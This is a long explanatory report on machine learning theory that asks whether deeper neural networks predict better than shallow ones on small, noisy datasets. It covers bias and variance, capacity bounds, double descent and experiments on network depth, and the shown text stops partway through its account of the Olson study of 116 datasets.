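# Do deeper neural networks beat shallow ones on small, noisy datasets?

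## Depth, noise and overfitting

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Its computing units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Networks with many layers have displaced most other methods for images, speech and text, where there are millions of examples and the right answer is seldom in doubt. Much applied statistics uses smaller datasets, such as records of a few hundred patients or a few decades of economic data, with outcomes that depend partly on things nobody measured. Researchers still disagree about whether extra layers improve predictions on such data or only give the network more ways to fit the noise.

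### What a network computes

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass from input to output without looping back. The layers in between are the hidden layers. With two of them, the network turns an input x, which is a list of numbers, into a prediction ŷ in three steps:

h₁ = g(W₁x + b₁),  h₂ = g(W₂h₁ + b₂),  ŷ = W₃h₂ + b₃

Each W is a table of weights and each b is a list of constants; together they are the parameters. The function g acts on each number separately and has to be nonlinear, because otherwise the three steps would reduce to a single linear formula and the extra layers would add nothing. A common choice of g returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

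Depth is the number of hidden layers, and width is the number of units in a hidden layer. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) also counts the output layer in the depth, so a depth-2 network there has a single hidden layer.

Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018), in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, fitted networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units to 116 public datasets, of which the median had 15 input features and 601 training examples. A layer of k units that receives m numbers has m × k weights and k constants. With 15 inputs, the first hidden layer therefore has 15 × 100 + 100 = 1,600 parameters. A single output adds 101, so a network with one hidden layer has 1,701. Each further hidden layer adds 100 × 100 + 100 = 10,100, so a network with ten has 92,601. With 601 training examples, the ten-layer network has 154 parameters per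 example, compared with fewer than three for the one-layer network.

Adding layers at a fixed width therefore raises both the depth and the parameter count, which leaves open which of the two made the difference. *Representational Capacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Bermeitinger, Hrycej and Handschuh, 2019) separates them by narrowing the layers as depth increases. For a task with 100 inputs and 50 outputs, its networks with one, three and five hidden layers had 20, 16 and 14 units per layer, giving 3,070, 3,010 and 3,004 parameters.

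### Bias, variance and irreducible error

Suppose that the inputs x partly determine an outcome y. The best possible predictor, f\*, gives for each x the average outcome among all cases with that x. Training produces some other function, f̂. For squared error, the expected error on a new case splits in two, and *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), a study of forecasting how people's lives turn out, sets out the derivation:

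E[(y − f̂(x))²] = E[(y − f\*(x))²] + E[(f\*(x) − f̂(x))²]

The square also produces a cross term, but that term averages to zero: at any given x, new outcomes average out to f\*(x), and the fitted model does not depend on them. What remains first is the irreducible error, which no choice of model changes. The second part is the learning error, and it splits again. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size, fitting the same kind of model to each, and averaging the fitted models into one function f̄. Then, in the form that Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, give it,

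expected squared error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

where bias² is the average of (f̄(x) − f\*(x))² and variance is the average of (f̂(x) − f̄(x))². Bias is the error of a model that is wrong even on average, as a straight line fitted to a curve must be. Variance is the error that comes from the fitted model changing with the training sample.

In an invented example, the irreducible error is 4. A rigid model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 0.5, while a flexible model has no bias and a variance of 3. The flexible model is right on average, but its total error is 7, compared with 5.5 for the rigid model. In simple cases a model's variance is proportional to the noise variance and inversely proportional to the number of examples, so either four times the data or a quarter of the noise variance would make the flexible model the better one.

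| Situation | Rigid model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5 | 4 + 0 + 3 = 7 |
| Four times the examples | 4 + 1 + 0.125 = 5.125 | 4 + 0 + 0.75 = 4.75 |
| A quarter of the noise | 1 + 1 + 0.125 = 2.125 | 1 + 0 + 0.75 = 1.75 |

In the textbook view, extra layers move a network from the middle column towards the right-hand one. Much of the dispute is about whether they raise variance this way.

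The identity holds only for squared error. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), which credits the three-way split to Geman and others in 1992, warns that classification losses, such as the share of wrong answers, have no equally clean version. Many of the experiments on small datasets count wrong answers. Bias and variance are still useful guides in those cases, but the three parts need not add up to the total error.

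A model overfits when it fits accidents of the training data, which raises its error on new data. Even a small model can overfit. In *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, Riley, Snell and colleagues fitted a linear regression with seven predictors to 262 patients with high blood pressure. The model explained 23% of the variation in the patients' final readings, or 21% after a correction for overfitting.

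A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including the noise. Classical statistics treats this as the worst case of overfitting, but test error can fall a second time as parameters are added beyond the point where interpolation first becomes possible, an effect known as double descent. Dar and colleagues add that nobody has settled how to measure the complexity of a model with more parameters than examples. A figure like 154 parameters per example is therefore a reason to suspect overfitting, but not proof on its own.

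### Where the noise comes from

Three different things go by the name of noise, and they call for different remedies.

Label noise consists of mistakes in the recorded outcome, such as a miscoded diagnosis. A model could in principle still predict the true answer. If a fifth of the yes-or-no labels flip at random in both the training and test records, a classifier that always predicts the true answer scores 80% on the test records. Label noise raises the variance of models trained on it and makes test scores inaccurate, but careful relabelling would fix both problems.

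Random outcomes are harder to deal with, because the inputs do not determine the label although every label is correct. For example, two patients with identical charts can fare differently. Olson and colleagues simulated points scattered over a square, always positive inside a central circle and positive 15% of the time outside it. The best rule calls points inside the circle positive and points outside it negative, and is wrong on 15% of the points outside. The circle covers only 7% of the square, so the lowest achievable error rate is about 14%, however much data is available. They put it at approximately 10%, but that figure is inconsistent with the areas.

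Input noise is error in the measured features, x. For example, a single clinic reading carries less information about a patient's outcome than their usual blood pressure would. Training on more patients measured the same way brings a model closer to the best predictor based on single readings, but that predictor is still worse than the best one based on usual blood pressure. Better measurements would narrow this gap.

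*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) separates prediction error into errors in the inputs, errors in the recorded outcome, the model's approximation error and irreducible error. A poor test score reflects the sum of all four, and you can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

### When a dataset counts as small

The usual measure of noise is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the unpredictable part. If the ratio is s, the best possible predictor explains a share s/(1 + s) of the outcome's variance, which is the highest R² any model can reach on new data. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) write in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* that, in their experience, an R² of 0.5 is rare for noisy observational data, 0.2 may be more typical,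 and even 0.02 would count as huge for financial returns.

They also ran a simulation with 200 examples and 100 inputs, using the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the lasso reached an R² of about 0.45 out of a possible 0.5. At a ratio of 0.25, it reached 0.1 out of a possible 0.2. With the same number of examples, the share of the available signal it recovered fell from about nine tenths to half.

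Papers on neural networks tend to sort datasets by row count alone. *Self-Normalizing Neural Networks* (2017), which tested a design for deep networks on 121 public datasets, drew the line between small and large at 1,000 data points. That is convenient, but it leaves out both the noise and the number of inputs, and for linear regression one can work out exactly how much they matter. When the true relation is linear and the inputs follow a normal distribution, ordinary least squares has an expected error above the irreducible part of

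σ²d / (n − d − 1)

with σ² the noise variance, d the number of inputs and n the number of examples, provided that n exceeds d + 1. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof. All of this excess is variance, as *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) points out for least squares with fewer parameters than examples.

The regression predicts better than the average outcome only if its excess error is smaller than the variance of the predictable part. The two are equal at n = d/R² + 1 rows, where d is the number of inputs and R² is the share of variance that can be explained at all. With 15 inputs and an explainable share of one half, the break-even point is 31 rows, and at 601 rows the excess error is under 3% of the noise variance. With 1,000 inputs and an explainable share of 0.1% (2% would count as huge in finance),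 the break-even point is 1,000,001 rows. A least-squares model fitted to a million such rows predicts no better than the average, so for prediction they are effectively a smaller dataset than the 601 rows.

Halving every coefficient of that useless regression would recover about half of the predictable part. This is a crude form of regularisation, a term for anything in training that limits variance.

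The exact numbers from this calculation don't apply to neural networks, because a network's parameters are not interchangeable with regression coefficients, but the direction of the effect does. Medical statisticians already use it to plan studies. Riley and colleagues calculate how many subjects a linear prediction model needs to keep its apparent R² no more than 0.05 above the corrected R². A model with 30 parameters needs 181 subjects when the predictors explain 70% of the variance and 421 when they explain 30%.

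A shortage of data can also look like irreducible noise. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, derive a lower bound on a model's learning error that rises with the number of inputs per observation. They prove it for methods whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes and extend it to neural networks through an approximation. In their tests on US stock market returns, the R² on new data was negative, which would ordinarily suggest that there was nothing to predict. Corrected for the bound, the same results imply that at least 20% of the variance is predictable in principle, compared with the 1 to 2% that the best existing models achieve. The 20% figure deserves some caution because the proof assumes that noise is equally strong at all times, whereas market turbulence comes in spells. Still, when a model does badly on a small dataset, the outcome may be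 unpredictable or there may be too few rows for the number of inputs, and collecting more data is useful only in the second case.

### Two meanings of "shallow", and five positions

Berner and colleagues use "shallow" for a network with a single hidden layer, as do Bermeitinger and colleagues. A slightly looser usage, common where datasets are small, allows two. Many applied papers instead use the word for methods that are not neural networks, such as linear models, support vector machines and ensembles of decision trees. Papers that compare "deep" with "shallow" methods in this sense test whether to use a neural network, not how many layers it should have. The main comparison of Olson and colleagues is an example, although they do not use the label. It included a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, and two ten-layer networks that differed only in regularisation,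 but no one-layer network.

Researchers disagree about how many layers to use on small, noisy datasets. Some keep to one or two hidden layers because they think each further layer increases variance more than it reduces bias. Others hold that large deep networks predict well even from a few hundred noisy examples, because something about training keeps their variance low despite their many parameters. A third group expects depth to help when the target function is built by feeding simple functions into one another. Others avoid the choice by pretraining a deep network on other, larger datasets and then adapting it to the small one. Many statisticians would use the simplest model that predicts as well as the rest, which may have no hidden layers.

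These positions agree more than their slogans suggest, and experiments could in principle settle the remaining disagreements. One is whether noisier outcomes reduce the number of layers that predicts best. Another is how many more examples an extra layer needs before it improves predictions, and whether that number depends on the depth itself or on the target. The third is whether regularisation, such as weight decay, dropout or early stopping, removes the disadvantage of depth on small datasets or only reduces it.

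## The case for few layers

The theoretical argument for using only one or two hidden layers starts from capacity, the range of functions a network can represent. The wider that range, the more data it takes to single out the right function. Extra layers increase capacity by adding parameters and by widening the range of functions that a given number of parameters can represent.

### How depth adds capacity

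The usual measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A model "shatters" a set of m inputs if, with suitable parameters, it can produce each of the 2^m ways to label them yes or no. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. A straight line that splits a plane into a yes side and a no side can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so its VC dimension is 3.

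This matters most when labels are noisy. A model that can shatter the training inputs can fit any labels, including wrong ones, so a perfect fit is not evidence of a real pattern.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, worked out how the VC dimension grows when the activation function consists of straight segments, as the common one does. If W is the number of parameters and L the number of layers, including the output layer, the largest VC dimension that a network of that size can have lies between

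c · W · L · log(W/L)  and  C · W · L · log W

where c and C are constants. Capacity can therefore grow roughly in proportion to parameters times layers, so of two networks with equally many parameters, the deeper one has the higher ceiling. The activation function matters here. If the units are step functions, which output only constants, depth drops out and the VC dimension is of order W log W.

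Parameters near the input add more capacity than parameters near the output. Bartlett and colleagues account for this with effective depth, the average number of layers from a parameter to the output, counting the parameter's own layer. The ten-layer networks of Olson and colleagues have 54 times as many parameters as a one-layer network of the same width, and an effective depth of 6.1 compared with 1.9. The upper bound depends on the product of parameter count and effective depth, which is 171 times larger for the deep network.

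The proof of the lower bound shows how layers can do this. Suppose a network has to be able to memorise any binary labels for 10,000 inputs arranged in a grid of 1,000 rows and 10 columns. The first layer holds one weight per row, and the ten binary digits of that weight encode the ten labels in the row. For each input, the first layer picks out the weight for its row, and the later layers strip off the digits two at a time until they reach the one for its column. By the formula in the proof, this takes 28 layers and 1,332 parameters, or about one parameter for every seven and a half labels.

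In classical learning theory, the number of examples needed to learn grows with the VC dimension. If the dimension grows while the dataset stays the same, more functions fit the data equally well. Which of them training returns then depends more on chance features of the sample, so variance increases.

The argument's weakness is that VC dimension measures what a network could fit across all settings of its parameters, while training produces only one. Ordinary training is unlikely to arrive at weights whose tenth binary digit carries a label. The bounds give a reason to doubt deep networks on small datasets, but they don't predict how badly a given network will do.

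### Deep or wide at the same size

*Deeper or Wider* (Yang and He, 2024) compares two ways of arranging the same number of parameters, W. Its wide networks have a fixed or nearly fixed number of layers, L. Its deep networks are thin, with a width that grows only as the logarithm of the depth, so almost every added parameter goes into a new layer and L grows nearly in proportion to W. The product W × L is therefore close to W² for the deep networks and close to W for the wide ones.

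They split the error in two. Approximation error is what remains when the network has the best possible parameters, and it plays the part of bias. Sampling error comes from having only M examples, and it is of the order of capacity divided by M, which means W/M for wide networks and W²/M for deep ones. In exchange, deep networks approximate better. For a target with d inputs and q bounded derivatives, the totals for squared error, without logarithms and constants, are

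wide: W^(−2q/d) + W/M

deep: W^(−4q/d) + W²/M

The formulas here follow the paper's theorem, which uses squared approximation errors because the sampling error they are added to is also in squared units. A summary table in the paper lists the approximation errors before squaring, as W^(−q/d) and W^(−2q/d).

If q is half of d, as for a target with one bounded derivative and two inputs, and every constant is 1, the totals are 1/W + W/M for the wide network and 1/W² + W²/M for the deep one. They are equal when M = W³, which is 8,000 examples for W = 20.

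| Examples | Wide, W = 20 | Deep, W = 20 | Either kind at its best W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 | 0.0025 + 0.4 = 0.4025 | 0.063 |
| 8,000 | 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525 | 0.0025 + 0.05 = 0.0525 | 0.022 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 + 0.0002 = 0.0502 | 0.0025 + 0.004 = 0.0065 | 0.0063 |

With 1,000 examples the deep network's error is almost six times that of the wide one, and with 100,000 it is about an eighth.

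The last column removes the restriction to 20 parameters. The wide network's total is smallest at W = √M and the deep network's at the fourth root of M, and both minima equal 2/√M. At 1,000 examples, that means about 32 parameters for the wide network and about 6 for the deep one. At any degree of smoothness, the two error rates are identical once each kind of network has its best size. In this theory, depth therefore carries a penalty only when the parameter count is held fixed. But practitioners seldom shrink a network as they deepen it. They usually add layers at a fixed width, which is the change the theory gives the clearest reason to avoid.

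These totals are upper bounds, so the actual errors need not cross where the bounds do. They also cover only networks with fewer parameters than examples, and Yang and He leave larger networks to future work. The theory also assumes that each example gives the exact value of the target, without noise, so sampling error arises only because M points do not determine the function everywhere else.

Their experiment was noise-free too. The target was a function of two inputs, the product of two random networks with 1,000 units each. They fitted one network with a single hidden layer of 20 units and another with four hidden layers of 10 units. The deeper network had lower test error than the shallow one with 10,000 training points (3.69 × 10⁻⁴ against 6.18 × 10⁻⁴), but higher test error with 1,000 (4.96 × 10⁻³ against 1.51 × 10⁻³).

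The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but the evidence is thin. Each figure averages three runs, and at 1,000 points the deeper network's results had a standard deviation of 4.46 × 10⁻³, nearly as large as their mean, so one bad run could account for much of the gap. The layer sizes also imply 81 parameters for the shallow network and 371 for the deep one, which makes the experiment as much a comparison of size as of depth.

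### When a deeper network fails to train

A deeper network can predict worse without overfitting. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports results for plain networks, which simply stack one layer on the next. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a 56-layer network had higher test and training errors than a 20-layer one. Overfitting cannot explain the higher training error, because an overfitted network fits its training data too closely. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs, a plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of the validation images and an 18-layer one 27.94%. The deeper network also had the higher training error, throughout training.

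In principle, a deeper network can always match a shallower one. If it copies the shallow network's layers and its added layers pass their input through unchanged, the two compute the same function. So if the deeper network ends up with a higher training error, the training procedure has failed to find settings that would do equally well.

He and colleagues' remedy was the shortcut connection, which adds a block's input x to the function F(x) computed by its layers, so that the block outputs F(x) + x. When the layers' weights are near zero, the input passes through almost unchanged, so the layers can easily learn to do nothing. With shortcuts and no extra parameters, the 34-layer network's error dropped to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for 18 layers. Networks with these shortcuts are called residual networks, or ResNets.

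People with small datasets need training error as well as test error to tell overfitting from failed training. If training error falls with depth while test error rises, the network is probably overfitting. If both rise, training has failed, and better starting weights or shortcut connections may help more than removing layers.

### Test error that falls and then rises

The best experimental evidence for a limit on depth comes from networks that trained successfully. In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021) trained ResNets with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, at three different widths. All of them fit the training images perfectly or almost perfectly. At every width, test loss fell with depth up to a point and then rose. In a single run with 5,000 images at one width, test loss also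 increased with depth.

They found the same thing in convolutional networks without shortcuts, on CIFAR-10 and on a shrunken version of ImageNet. As those networks got deeper, their test accuracy fell towards that of a fully connected network, and sometimes below it. A fully connected network is not designed to treat neighbouring pixels as related, so the extra layers had removed the advantage that the convolutional networks started with.

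A further test did not involve training a network. A kernel method predicts the outcome for a new case as a weighted combination of the training outcomes, with weights that depend on how similar the cases are. Many network designs have a matching kernel, which gives the predictions that the trained network would approach if its width grew without limit. Nichani and colleagues computed this kernel for convolutional networks of increasing depth and fitted it to 500 images, half planes and half trucks. This calculation uses no random starting point or optimisation, and the fit is exact at every depth. The test error again fell up to a critical depth and rose beyond it.

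Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They compared networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, with random networks, considering only networks with zero training error. With few examples, extra width improved predictions, which they attributed to the training procedure. Extra depth worsened predictions similarly in trained and random networks, so they concluded that the architecture causes the harm.

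### Bias and variance, measured by depth

If bias falls quickly over the first layers while variance keeps climbing, test error should be U-shaped. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured bias and variance separately in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. They split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into halves, trained one network on each half and recorded how far the two networks' predictions for the same test image differed. They used three random splits to estimate the variance. They counted the rest of the squared error as bias, so their bias includes any irreducible error.

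Across ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, bias fell and variance rose with depth. When a network was widened instead, variance first rose and then fell. This evidence supports the claim by advocates of few layers that depth increases variance. However, the differences in variance between depths were around 0.01, small next to the changes in bias, and total error usually fell as layers were added.

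That may not carry over to a few hundred noisy records. If variance in these networks were inversely proportional to the number of examples, as in simple cases, a gap of 0.01 at 25,000 images would grow to 0.1 at 2,500, and noisier labels would widen it further. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows how a small variance penalty on a large, clean dataset could be much larger on a small, noisy one.

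Results for fully connected networks, which are closer to what people fit to tables of data, are less consistent. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* increased depth while keeping width fixed and trained all networks to the same very low training loss.

| Type of fully connected network | Effect of depth |
|---|---|
| Plain stack of layers | Variance rose roughly linearly; test error was lowest at 3 layers |
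| Shortcut around every second layer | Test error was lowest at 21 layers |
| Starting weights that keep signals from growing or shrinking between layers | Variance rose slowly; going from 25 to 200 layers raised test error by about 0.1% |

The plain networks support the advice to stay shallow about as strongly as any experiment does. But one design change moved the best depth from 3 layers to 21, and careful starting weights made extra depth almost harmless. All these networks fitted the training data, so comparing training errors would not have revealed any problem with the plain ones. The variance that each layer adds evidently depends on how the layers are connected and on the starting weights.

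### Why an intermediate depth can be best

Nichani and colleagues also offered an explanation of their U-shape, based on a simplified model. They removed the nonlinear activation function and let the width go to infinity. The trained network then makes the same predictions as a kernel method in which the similarity of two images x and x′ is

xᵀ Θ x′

where Θ is a table with one row and one column for each pixel. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight given to the product of pixel i in one image and pixel j in the other. Depth affects the predictions only through Θ.

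For a one-dimensional image and filters that span three pixels, each added layer replaces every entry of Θ with the sum of that entry and its two neighbours along the diagonal. Entries outside the table count as zero. In a network that ends by averaging over all positions, Θ starts as a table of ones. Two images then count as similar if their average brightness is similar, which is too crude for recognising objects.

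At great depth the opposite problem appears. Shorter diagonals lose more at the edges of the table with each layer. In an image of four pixels, each layer eventually multiplies the main diagonal by about 2.62 and the diagonals next to it by about 2.41. After enough layers only the main diagonal matters, and the similarity compares images one pixel at a time. At intermediate depths it compares patches, which get smaller as the network gets deeper. If recognising the object depends on patches of a certain size, the best depth is the one that compares patches of about that size.

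They proved more generally that the bias shrinks as Θ moves towards the matrix of pairwise products of the true coefficients, and that the variance is smallest when Θ is proportional to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. To check this, they took 100 handwritten zeros and ones, treated them as the whole population and fitted the model to 10 at a time. The average loss over 20 trials fell and then rose with depth, and was lowest near the depth at which Θ came closest to the true coefficients.

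This explanation differs from the capacity argument. The labels in the handwriting check were an exact linear function of the pixels, so the U-shape appeared without any noise to overfit. Excess depth did harm because it built the wrong assumption about images into the model. Variance doesn't have to rise with depth in this model either. Nichani and colleagues constructed an example, using suitable correlations between the inputs, where variance was lowest at depth 50. Depth has no effect if the filters wrap around the edges of the image instead of meeting zeros there.

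The model is also specific to convolutional networks. Without the activation function, the kernel of a fully connected network is the ordinary product xᵀx′ at every depth, up to a constant factor. So the model doesn't predict a U-shape for a fully connected network trained on data such as patient records, where columns have no natural neighbours. If depth hurts there, the cause must be something else, and the variance measurements are better evidence for it.

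### What the U-shape leaves untested

Defenders of depth can point out that the U-shaped curves come from networks that interpolate. With noisy outcomes, a careful analyst would usually stop training early or penalise large weights to avoid fitting the noise. Nichani and colleagues' results give this reply some support. Test loss levelled off without clearly rising in their narrowest ResNets, which had not reached zero training loss even at large depths. They also acknowledge that scaling studies of image networks have found test loss falling with depth, and they attribute the difference to those networks not interpolating.

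The second gap, label noise, works in the opposite direction. Nichani and colleagues added no label noise, and CIFAR-10 labels are mostly correct. Yang and colleagues found that replacing some training labels with random ones increased variance, but they varied the network's width, not its depth. If noise raises variance more in deep networks than in shallow ones, the experiments without added noise understate the harm from extra layers. An experiment that varied depth on a small dataset, with and without label noise and with and without interpolation, would address both gaps. No such experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

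Recent work challenges the capacity argument itself. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, studied a very crude training method, which picks at random from all parameter settings that fit the training data. They proved that it predicts well if a much smaller network could also have produced the data and there are enough examples. This holds even when the network is large enough to fit anything, a case where classical theory gives no such guarantee. The large network can reproduce each small one in an enormous number of ways, with the spare units having almost no effect, so settings that behave like the small network vastly outnumber settings that fit the data but predict badly.

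Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the probability of a wrong prediction is the product of the widths and depths of two networks, the one the analyst uses and a smaller one that could explain the data, divided by the number of examples. If the smaller network has 2 layers of 5 units and the analyst's has 10 layers of 100 units, the product is 5 × 2 × 100 × 10 = 10,000. The VC bound's product is about 100,000 parameters times 10 layers, or 1,000,000, so the new bound needs about a hundredth of the data for the same guarantee.

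This improvement makes VC dimension a poor guide to how large networks behave when data are plentiful, but it helps much less with small, noisy datasets. With 601 examples, the bound here is about 17, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound also still grows in proportion to the depth of the large network.

Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets in which an adversary has altered some labels and the network has to fit those labels too. With many examples and growing depth, the bound approaches the share of altered labels times the width of the network. For a width of 100, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a hundred is altered, and most datasets for which people recommend shallow networks are much noisier than that.

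## The case that large deep networks cope with small, noisy data

The weak point of the capacity argument is that training returns only one of the functions a network could represent. Defenders of large networks accept that a network with 154 parameters per example can fit any noise, but they hold that ordinary training still tends to find a function that predicts well.

### Memorising random labels

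In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with random ones and trained standard networks on them with unchanged settings. One was a small Inception-type convolutional network with 1,649,402 parameters, or 33 per photograph. It fitted the random labels perfectly, and its accuracy on the test photographs was 9.78%, which is chance level for ten classes. When trained on the true labels without regularisation, the same network also fitted its training data perfectly, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

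Capacity was the same in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference. Any guarantee based only on what a network can fit must hold for both runs, so it can't guarantee a score better than chance. Adding weight decay and randomly cropping the photographs raised the score on true labels to 89.05%, so regularisation helped, but the network predicted well without it.

Zhang and colleagues then randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching 90% when all were random. A network that memorises some wrong labels can evidently still learn from the correct ones. However, noise reduced accuracy at every level, and the dataset of 50,000 photographs was much larger than those this report considers.

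Linear regression with more input variables than examples suggests why training might favour good functions. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit such data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero only adds multiples of the training input vectors to the coefficients, so it ends at the one exact fit that is a combination of those vectors. This fit also has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, although nothing in the procedure penalises large ones. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a similar effect, implicit regularisation, operates in neural networks. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) had already proposed it after experiments with one-hidden-layer networks on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Adding hidden units kept improving predictions slightly, even with 5% of the labels randomised.

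Implicit regularisation leaves much of what a network predicts on unseen inputs undetermined. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks which perfectly memorise the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen inputs. Such disagreement adds variance, which averaging several networks would reduce.

### Double descent and width

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits, increasing the number of hidden units each time. With ten classes, a network needs roughly ten parameters per example to fit the training data exactly. Here that meant 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Test error peaked near that size and then fell again. In a simpler model, where training adjusted only the output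 weights, test error after the peak fell well below the best result of the smaller models.

Their explanation is again small weights. At the threshold, essentially only one function fits all the examples, and fitting every wrong label takes very large weights. A wider network has many exact fits, and training tends to find one with smaller weights. In an illustration with ten data points, the size of the weights (the square root of their summed squares, after scaling) was about 695 with 40 random units and 159 with 4,000. Both curves passed through all ten points, but the 4,000-unit curve was much smoother.

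The threshold is low on a small dataset. With 601 yes-or-no outcomes and 15 inputs, a network with one hidden layer has as many parameters as examples at about 35 units. An analyst who chose 35 units to be cautious and trained until the training error reached zero might end up at the peak in test error. The ten-layer network of Olson and colleagues is far past the threshold.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, reproduced the effect in larger networks, including 18-layer residual networks and Transformers, the design behind modern language models. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error levelled off near the threshold, but it peaked when they corrupted some of the labels. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports a similar pattern on only 4,000 MNIST digits, with a clear peak when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong.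 Near the threshold, extra data can make a network worse. In *Deep Double Descent*, some sizes of Transformer translated worse when trained on 4.5 times as many sentences, because the larger sample had moved the threshold up to their size.

These experiments varied width and held depth fixed, as Nichani and colleagues point out, but Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis is broader. They define a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error, and conjecture that once this number is well above the size of the training set, any change that raises it lowers test error. Extra layers would normally raise it, so the conjecture should cover depth too. But Nichani and colleagues found that test error followed a U-shaped curve as depth increased in networks that already interpolated, which is evidence against the conjecture for depth.

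### When the second descent fails

Even for width, a second descent doesn't make interpolation a good idea when the outcome is very noisy. Take the smallest exact fit in a linear regression with d inputs and n examples, where d is greater than n + 1 and the inputs are independent, normal and equally variable. Its expected error above the irreducible part is

r²(1 − n/d) + σ²n / (d − n − 1)

where r² is the variance of the predictable part and σ² the noise variance. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* derives the limiting form for large datasets. The r² term is bias, because n examples determine the coefficients in only n of d directions. The σ² term is variance, which is enormous when d is just above n and shrinks as d grows.

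Always predicting the average has an excess error of r². The regression beats it only if d/(d − n − 1) is below the signal-to-noise ratio, r²/σ². Since d/(d − n − 1) always exceeds 1, the exact fit is worse than the average at a ratio of 1 or less, no matter how many inputs there are. A ratio of 1 corresponds to an explainable R² of 0.5, which Hastie and colleagues regard as rare for noisy observational data. This result doesn't predict how neural networks will perform, because real inputs are correlated and networks build their own features. But it illustrates a general warning in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that performance beyond the threshold depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and that larger models need not predict better.

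Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found a comparable limit in neural networks. When label noise was high enough relative to the number of examples, test error rose a second time at large widths, and an intermediate width predicted best. Surprisingly, a stronger penalty on large weights, which is a standard remedy for noise, made this second rise worse. One would expect a high ratio of noise to examples in small, noisy datasets.

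According to *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026), the second descent in the original demonstration on digits may be an artefact of a change in how Belkin and colleagues set the starting weights, because it began exactly where they made that change. The same paper did find double descent in the number of hidden units on CIFAR data. Double descent also occurs outside neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces it with a linear model and traces it back at least three decades before the recent interest.

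### Wide networks on very few images

Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) provide the most extensive evidence that width is harmless when examples are few. In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, they trained image networks on subsets of standard datasets, some with only a few images per class. On ImageNet, a ResNet-101 with 16 times the usual number of parameters did no worse than the standard one, even with about 2.3 training images per class. On CIFAR-10, a network with three hidden layers was close to optimal with 1,024 to 2,048 units per layer at every sample size. They concluded that there is no need to shrink a network when data are scarce.

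The networks did overfit in one way when they memorised small training sets. Their error rates on new images levelled off, but they became far too confident, which made the loss on their predicted probabilities much worse. Rescaling their confidence with a single number, fitted on held-out data, largely fixed this. Checking for overconfidence matters when a model is used to estimate a patient's risk, not just to answer yes or no.

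Bornschein and colleagues also compared network designs, sometimes changing the number of hidden layers. Among networks large enough to interpolate, they never found a pair whose ranking clearly reversed between small and large samples. If that held generally, the depth that predicts best with 50,000 examples would also be best with 100. Yang and He's crossover doesn't contradict this, because their networks had fewer parameters than examples. But the labels in these image collections are mostly correct, so the rankings might not hold under heavy label noise.

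### Ten layers on 116 small datasets

Olson and colleagues wanted to test neural networks on the kind of small, noisy data found in ordinary data analysis. They used 116 datasets from the UCI repository, a public archive covering subjects such as credit scoring, ecology and health. The smallest had ten observations, and some had classes of very unequal size.

A ten-layer network of the same design was trained on each dataset for 200 passes through the data, with no tuning. A second version added dropout, which switches off a random 15% of the units at each training step. The baseline was a random forest of 500 trees with default settings, because random forests had ranked first in an earlier study of 147 classifiers on these datasets.

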